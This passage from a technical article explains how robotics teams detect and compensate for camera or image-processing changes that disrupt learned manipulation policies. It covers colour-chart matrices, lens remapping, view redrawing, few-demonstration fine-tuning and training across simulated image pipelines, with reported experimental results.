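| R/G | 1.000 | 0.005 | 0.963 | −21 |
| B/G | 1.000 | 0.005 | 1.001 | +0.6 |

Brightness alone would leave the team unsure whether the images had changed. The red ratio would show the change clearly, because even a single new frame's ratio would be about 7 spreads below the training average.

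Ten rollouts reveal far less than ten photographs of the card because each rollout yields only a success or a failure. In Cowling's simulation, even a drop in success rate from 70% to 40% usually went undetected with ten rollouts. The measurement from each photograph averages thousands of pixels on the card, so it varies little between shots, and ten photographs take less than a second.

The image test's speed can make it look more certain than it is. Frames from one session share the same lamps and camera start-up, so the spread should include differences between sessions recorded on different days. A team that checks four independent measurements every morning and reacts to anything beyond two spreads would get a false alarm on about one morning in six. With a limit of four spreads, false alarms would occur about once in 4,000 mornings, and the red shift in the example would still trigger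 the alarm.

### Comparing the policy's actions

Image measurements show that something has changed, but not whether the policy is sensitive to the change. A team can test this without moving the robot by running the same scenes through the old and new pipelines and comparing the actions the policy outputs.

Where the ISP runs on the robot's computer, as with Raspberry Pi cameras, the team can store raw frames from a few hundred moments in the demonstrations, process each frame with the old and the new software, and run the policy on both versions. The joint readings and the instruction stay the same, so any difference in the actions comes from the images, provided the policy always gives the same actions for the same inputs. Diffusion Policy, for example, does so only if both runs use the same random numbers.

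A USB webcam usually won't deliver raw frames, so the team can instead photograph the arm and some objects in about 20 fixed arrangements before and after the update. The arm and objects have to return to exactly the same positions, or the comparison will also measure their displacement.

Noise also makes the policy's outputs vary slightly between two photographs of an unchanged scene, and this variation is the baseline. Suppose the sideways target for the gripper typically differs by 3 mm between such photographs, in random directions. Over 200 independent frames, these differences average out to about 0.2 mm. If the new pipeline shifts the target by an average of 1 mm to the left, the shift is nearly five times that and almost certainly real. It is probably harmless for picking up a ball but could matter for inserting a plug.

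The average should keep its sign, because a constant shift in one direction matters more than random errors that cancel out. A separate check of the moments just before a grasp is also useful, because a colour change may not affect the policy's approach but still make it close the gripper too early.

Replaying frames can't show how errors develop during a rollout, because each action in a rollout changes the next image. A large, consistent difference in the actions is a good reason to stop using the robot until the team finds the cause. If the difference is small, the team still needs to run some rollouts, starting with the tasks that leave the least room for error.

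## How can a policy be kept working on a new image pipeline?

A team's four main options, from least to most effort, are to restore the old settings or software version, convert the new images to look like the old ones, fine-tune the policy on images from the new camera, or retrain it on images from several pipelines. Most robot experiments with these methods moved a simulated camera without changing its sensor or ISP, so they are weaker evidence about changes in colour, noise or sharpness.

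### Restoring the old images at the source

Only going back to the old firmware, driver or resizing code can reproduce the old processing exactly. This takes almost no work if the team recorded the versions and settings. It isn't possible if the vendor blocks old firmware, as RealSense does on new D455 cameras, or if the replacement camera is a different model.

A team whose new camera is a different model can bring its images closer to the old camera's by using the new camera's own controls. It can adjust the exposure until a grey card has its old brightness, then adjust the red and blue gains until the card has its old colour. This is better than correcting the finished picture, because the camera applies these settings before it rounds the image to 256 levels. Switching off any local tone mapping that the old camera didn't have also helps.

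### Matching colours with a chart

A 3×3 matrix can correct much of the remaining colour difference. Kim and colleagues fitted their phone-to-robot matrix by photographing a chart of 24 coloured patches with both cameras under controlled lighting. They took the median colour of each patch in each camera's photographs and undid the gamma encoding to make the values proportional to light intensity.

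The robot camera's colours form a matrix P with 24 rows, one per patch, and three columns for red, green and blue. The phone's colours form a matrix Q of the same shape. The goal is the matrix M that brings QM closest to P, so that the sum of squared errors is as small as possible:

minimise ‖P − QM‖²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to M is zero:

Qᵀ(P − QM) = 0

Solving for M gives

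M* = (QᵀQ)⁻¹QᵀP

P always holds the colours to imitate, and Q holds the colours to convert. Kim and colleagues were preparing training images for the robot's camera, so P came from that camera. A team that wants to keep an existing policy after replacing a camera needs P from the old camera and Q from the new one. Swapping P and Q would roughly double the colour difference instead of removing it.

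Suppose a chart has only four patches, and the old camera gave everything a warm tint. The table lists linear red, green and blue values.

| Patch | New camera (Q) | Old camera (P) | After conversion (QM*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.40, 0, 0 | 0.44, 0.04, 0 | 0.44, 0.04, 0.02 |
| Green | 0, 0.40, 0 | 0.04, 0.32, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.32, 0.06 |
| Blue | 0, 0, 0.40 | 0, 0.04, 0.20 | 0, 0.04, 0.22 |
| Grey | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.48, 0.40, 0.32 | 0.48, 0.40, 0.30 |

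The formula gives

```
R' = 1.10 R + 0.10 G
G' = 0.10 R + 0.80 G + 0.10 B
B' = 0.05 R + 0.15 G + 0.55 B
```

No matrix fits all four patches exactly, so the least-squares solution leaves an error of 0.02 in the blue value of each.

To convert a live frame, software undoes the gamma encoding, applies the matrix to every pixel, clips the results to the range 0 to 1 and encodes them again. With a gamma of 2.2, a grey table at (118, 118, 118) becomes (128, 118, 104), which has the warm tint of the training images. Applying the matrix without first undoing the gamma would give (142, 118, 88), a much stronger tint.

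Both cameras need locked settings while they photograph the chart, and the new camera's settings have to stay locked afterwards, because M* is correct for only one pair of settings. If the old camera recorded the demonstrations in automatic mode, its colours varied from frame to frame and no single P describes them, so M* can match the new camera's colours only to those of a typical frame.

If the old camera is broken, the team may have no chart photograph from it. Kim and colleagues also lacked a chart when they matched the colours of simulated objects to the ordinary photographs they had reconstructed them from. They multiplied each colour channel by the ratio of the object's average value in the photograph to its average in the simulated image, and limited the ratio to between 0.5 and 3. When they tried a full matrix instead, some entries exceeded 6, which clipped colours and shifted hues.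 A robot team could calculate the three ratios from the gripper, which often appears in both old and new images.

In the humanoid experiments, policies trained on the calibrated images succeeded in 60 of 90 rollouts across three tasks, compared with 30 of 90 for policies trained on images from a conventional simulator. These results do not show how much the colour matching helped, because the calibrated images also had photorealistic backgrounds and the camera mode differed between the groups. The team later reran one task with the camera mode matched, but the backgrounds still differed. Isolating the effect of the colours would require training policies on uncalibrated images with the same photorealistic backgrounds.

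The colours may not have to match very closely. When the team switched the robot's camera to automatic mode, the matrix was no longer exactly right, but the drop in success was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

### What conversion can't restore

Software can remove information from an image but can't recover information that the camera never delivered. A new camera that delivers more than the old one is therefore fairly easy to adapt, because software can crop a wider view or blur finer texture. There is no real solution when the new camera delivers less. A matrix can't separate a white label from the box behind it if both are clipped, and sharpening can't restore wood grain that denoising has removed. If the new lens has a narrower view, objects near the edge of the old picture are missing.

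A matrix can't reproduce local tone mapping either, because it converts each pixel without using the surrounding ones, but a neural network can use them. The Uni-ISP network by Li and colleagues converts a phone's picture into an estimate of the light that reached the sensor, then renders that estimate in the style of another phone. Separate parts of the network handle global changes, such as exposure, and local ones, such as tone mapping. The team added a short list of learned numbers to describe each phone, because training earlier networks on a mix of pictures from several phones gave unsatisfactory results.

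The first step reached 32.7 decibels, or a typical error of about 6 levels out of 255 by the earlier formula. Training also required pictures of the same scenes from every phone. Software had to warp these to line them up, which blurred them, so the team added a correction to stop the network from learning the blur. On a robot, such a network could also fill a clipped area with plausible detail that isn't there, whereas a matrix is less accurate but can't create false edges.

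### Correcting for a different lens

If the new camera sits exactly where the old one did, software can correct for differences in focal length, image centre and distortion. For every pixel in the image the policy expects, it calculates where the new camera recorded light from the same direction. In the horizontal direction, with u the pixel's position, c the image centre and f the focal length in pixels, the steps are:

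x = (u − c) / f, using the old camera's values

x′ = x · (1 + k₁r²), where k₁ describes the new lens's distortion

u′ = f′x′ + c′, using the new camera's values

Here r² = x² + y², and y is the vertical counterpart of x. If the old lens distorted the picture too, the software has to undo that distortion when calculating x.

Suppose f is 600, f′ is 500, both image centres are at 320 and k₁ is 0.25. For a pixel at 560, halfway up the image, x is 0.4 and x′ is 0.416, so the software copies the colour from position 528 in the new image. Without the distortion term it would use position 520, which is off by 8 pixels, or 8 mm on an object half a metre away.

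If the new focal length were 720 instead, with no distortion, the camera would cover only part of the old view. In a 640-pixel-wide image, a strip of about 53 pixels on each side would stay blank.

The correction requires accurate values for the new lens. Teams usually get these by photographing a printed pattern, but a robot can also measure them itself. In *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* (Hwang, Seo and Won, 2026), a simulated robot moved its fingertips to known positions. Comparing these with where the fingertips appeared in the image gave the focal length, the image centre and the camera's position. The robot estimated the distortion using the fact that the table is flat.

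The robot succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts with a new gripper, camera position, lens and lighting, but in only 1 when the team set the lens distortion to zero. This robot planned its grasps geometrically from measured depth, so it may depend more on exact geometry than a learned policy does.

### When the camera has also moved

A replacement camera rarely ends up in exactly the same position. Moving a camera shifts near objects more than distant ones in its image, so rescaling and undistorting can't correct for the shift. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network to redraw the scene from the training camera's position and with its focal length. The network needs the position and intrinsics of both cameras. The policy receives the redrawn images, and its weights stay unchanged.

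The team tested this on LIBERO's simulated household tasks. When the fixed camera was moved, the conversion raised π0.5's success rate from 69.9% to 94.5%. A π0.5 policy fine-tuned on images from many viewpoints reached 87.2%. When the wrist camera was moved, the conversion raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 28.6% to 88.6%. Redrawing two images took about 37 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, fast enough for a policy that runs ten times a second.

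These results are probably better than a robot team could expect without further work, because the network was trained on images from the same simulator, though with different objects, and the simulator gave it exact camera positions. The researchers also ran the method on a real robot with an iPhone, a ZED and a RealSense camera. *Homeward* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that this kind of redrawing blurs or omits details of the scene. Its own method preserves what the camera observed and redraws only the arm.

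### How many new demonstrations does a policy need?

When conversion isn't good enough, the team can record a few demonstrations with the new camera and fine-tune the policy on them. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurement of how many demonstrations the policy needs. It compares several ways of fine-tuning π0.5 on a single demonstration of each LIBERO task from a new viewpoint.

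Their smallest method changes only the list of features that the policy's vision network produces for each part of an image. If F is a feature, the adapted value is

(1 + γ) · F + β

with one γ and one β for each of the 2,048 features, or about 4,000 numbers in all. A larger method slightly adjusts the vision network itself. The largest, LoRA, is a standard technique that here adjusts the whole policy. The table gives success rates in percent.

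| Adaptation | Trained numbers | New viewpoints | Changed lighting | Noise and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.5 | 96.2 | 93.5 |
| Scale and shift features | 4,000 | 87.1 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Adjust vision network | 4.7 million | 90.8 | 96.8 | 94.6 |
| LoRA | 467 million | 90.3 | 96.5 | 94.5 |

One demonstration per task recovered most of the loss, and adjusting 4,000 parameters worked nearly as well as adjusting 467 million. The team concludes that a new viewpoint mainly disrupts how the policy represents the scene and leaves its ability to choose movements intact. If that is right, a new lens or ISP may need equally little data. These results can't confirm this, because lighting, noise and blur caused so little loss that there was hardly anything to recover.

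The team repeated the procedure on a real Franka arm with one demonstration for each of five tasks, and reported consistent success but no success rates. No published robot study appears to have varied the number of demonstrations after a change of sensor or ISP. A sensible approach is therefore to record a few demonstrations, fine-tune a small part of the policy, and test the policy before recording more.

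Teams that train in simulation may not need new demonstrations. Kim and colleagues' simulator stores the robot's movements separately from the appearance of the scene. Redrawing 50 demonstrations with a new appearance took about six minutes of computing, while recording 50 new ones took an operator more than an hour and a half. Kim and colleagues used this method for new objects and tables. For a new camera in the same position, a new chart photograph and lens calibration might be enough to redraw the training images before retraining.

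### Training on several cameras

Companies with many robots or cars in use often have several camera generations running at once. The company comma still supports older devices while selling the comma four, whose driver-facing camera sits in a different place from the one in the comma three and 3X. In *openpilot 0.10.3*, comma describes gradually adding comma four recordings to the training set of its driver-monitoring model. It also asks comma four owners to allow uploads from the driver-facing camera.

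comma's stated reason is the camera's position, not its colours or processing. The release notes include a chart of the mix of devices, but no test of how the model's accuracy depends on that mix. They therefore show that a company trains on mixed devices, not how much new footage is enough.

The company's public driving dataset, *comma 1M*, also mixes recordings from the comma two, three, 3X and four, which differ in resolution and field of view. A model trained on this mix has to handle several cameras, but it may not work with the next one.

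### Training on simulated pipelines

A team with only one camera can create variety by running the same raw images through different simulated ISPs. This requires saving raw images with the demonstrations, because nobody can recover the raw images exactly from finished pictures. It also lets the team reprocess old demonstrations after an ISP update. Raw images alone do not solve the problem, since ISP4ML's classifier lost about 22 points when the sensor changed and no ISP evened out the difference.

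*Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) measured how much such changes affect two networks, one that classified white blood cells in microscope images and one that marked cars in drone images. The team combined three demosaicing methods, two sharpening methods and two denoising methods into twelve ISPs, trained networks on each and tested them on all twelve. It also tested them on generic corruptions, such as noise and blur, that software applied to finished pictures. The scores run from 0 to 1.

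| Test images | Blood cells, accuracy | Cars, overlap with correct area |
|---|---|---|
| Same ISP as in training | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Other simulated ISPs | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Generic corruptions | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The generic corruptions did far more damage than the other ISPs, and different networks did best under them. For blood cells, the three training ISPs that gave the best results under generic corruptions all ranked outside the top three across the twelve ISPs. A policy's score on artificially degraded images is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a firmware update. The simulated ISPs all processed the same raw data, so the test doesn't cover differences between sensors and lenses.

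Colour augmentation, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and colour during training, is much easier to add than simulated ISPs, but it seems to cover only a small part of real pipeline changes. Oala and colleagues trained their networks with common augmentations, and the networks still lost accuracy on other ISPs. In the ImageNet-ES experiment, simple colour changes helped a classifier far less than training on pictures from the test camera did. Colour augmentation acts on the finished picture, so it can't reproduce a different demosaicing method. Large random hue shifts could also harm a policy that has to distinguish a red block from an orange one.

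Oala and colleagues also built a differentiable ISP, one in which software can calculate how a small change to each processing step affects the network's error. This allowed them to search for the most harmful settings. If V is the set of images with normal settings and Ṽ the set with altered ones, the search minimises

λ‖V − Ṽ‖² − error(Ṽ)

One method searches for pipeline settings that increase the network's error while changing the pixels as little as possible, with λ setting how heavily pixel changes count. For the blood-cell network, changes to the black level and denoising were the most harmful. At one search setting, blurring changed the pixels almost twice as much as the black level did, but the resulting drop in accuracy was about a third smaller. A small average pixel difference between two pipelines therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will work on both.

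The team could also train the ISP together with the network. On dark microscope images, this raised accuracy by up to 25 percentage points in the first half of training, but gave no similar benefit on the drone images. The trained ISP produced visible artefacts that apparently helped the network. A policy trained this way might perform better, but it would depend on an ISP that no ordinary camera has.

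### Representations that ignore the ISP

Another approach is to train a network to produce the same internal description of a scene regardless of which ISP processed the picture. Guo, Luo and Wu (2023), in *Learning Degradation-Independent Representations for Camera ISP Pipelines*, converted good photographs back into approximate raw images and processed each one twice with random ISP settings. This gave two versions, x₁ and x₂, of the same scene. They then trained a network to find a description r that maximises

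I(r; x₁) − I(r; x₁ | x₂)

The first term is the amount of information r contains about x₁. The second is the part of that information that x₂ doesn't share, such as a tint that only x₁ has. Additional networks brought r closer to the description of a clean photograph and turned r back into an ordinary picture for an existing object detector.

The detector's average precision was 34.1 out of 100 with a simulated ISP's default settings and 63.9 with the new method. Another method, which only tuned the ISP's settings for the detector, reached 62.8, so most of the gain did not require the new representation. For outlining objects, the corresponding scores were 22.7, 56.3 and 54.2.

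Guo and colleagues did not test a robot policy. Their method could harm one, because it favours information that survives in both versions of a picture. If one random ISP setting blurs away the edge of a small plug, the network may learn to ignore that edge, even though a robot would need it to insert the plug.
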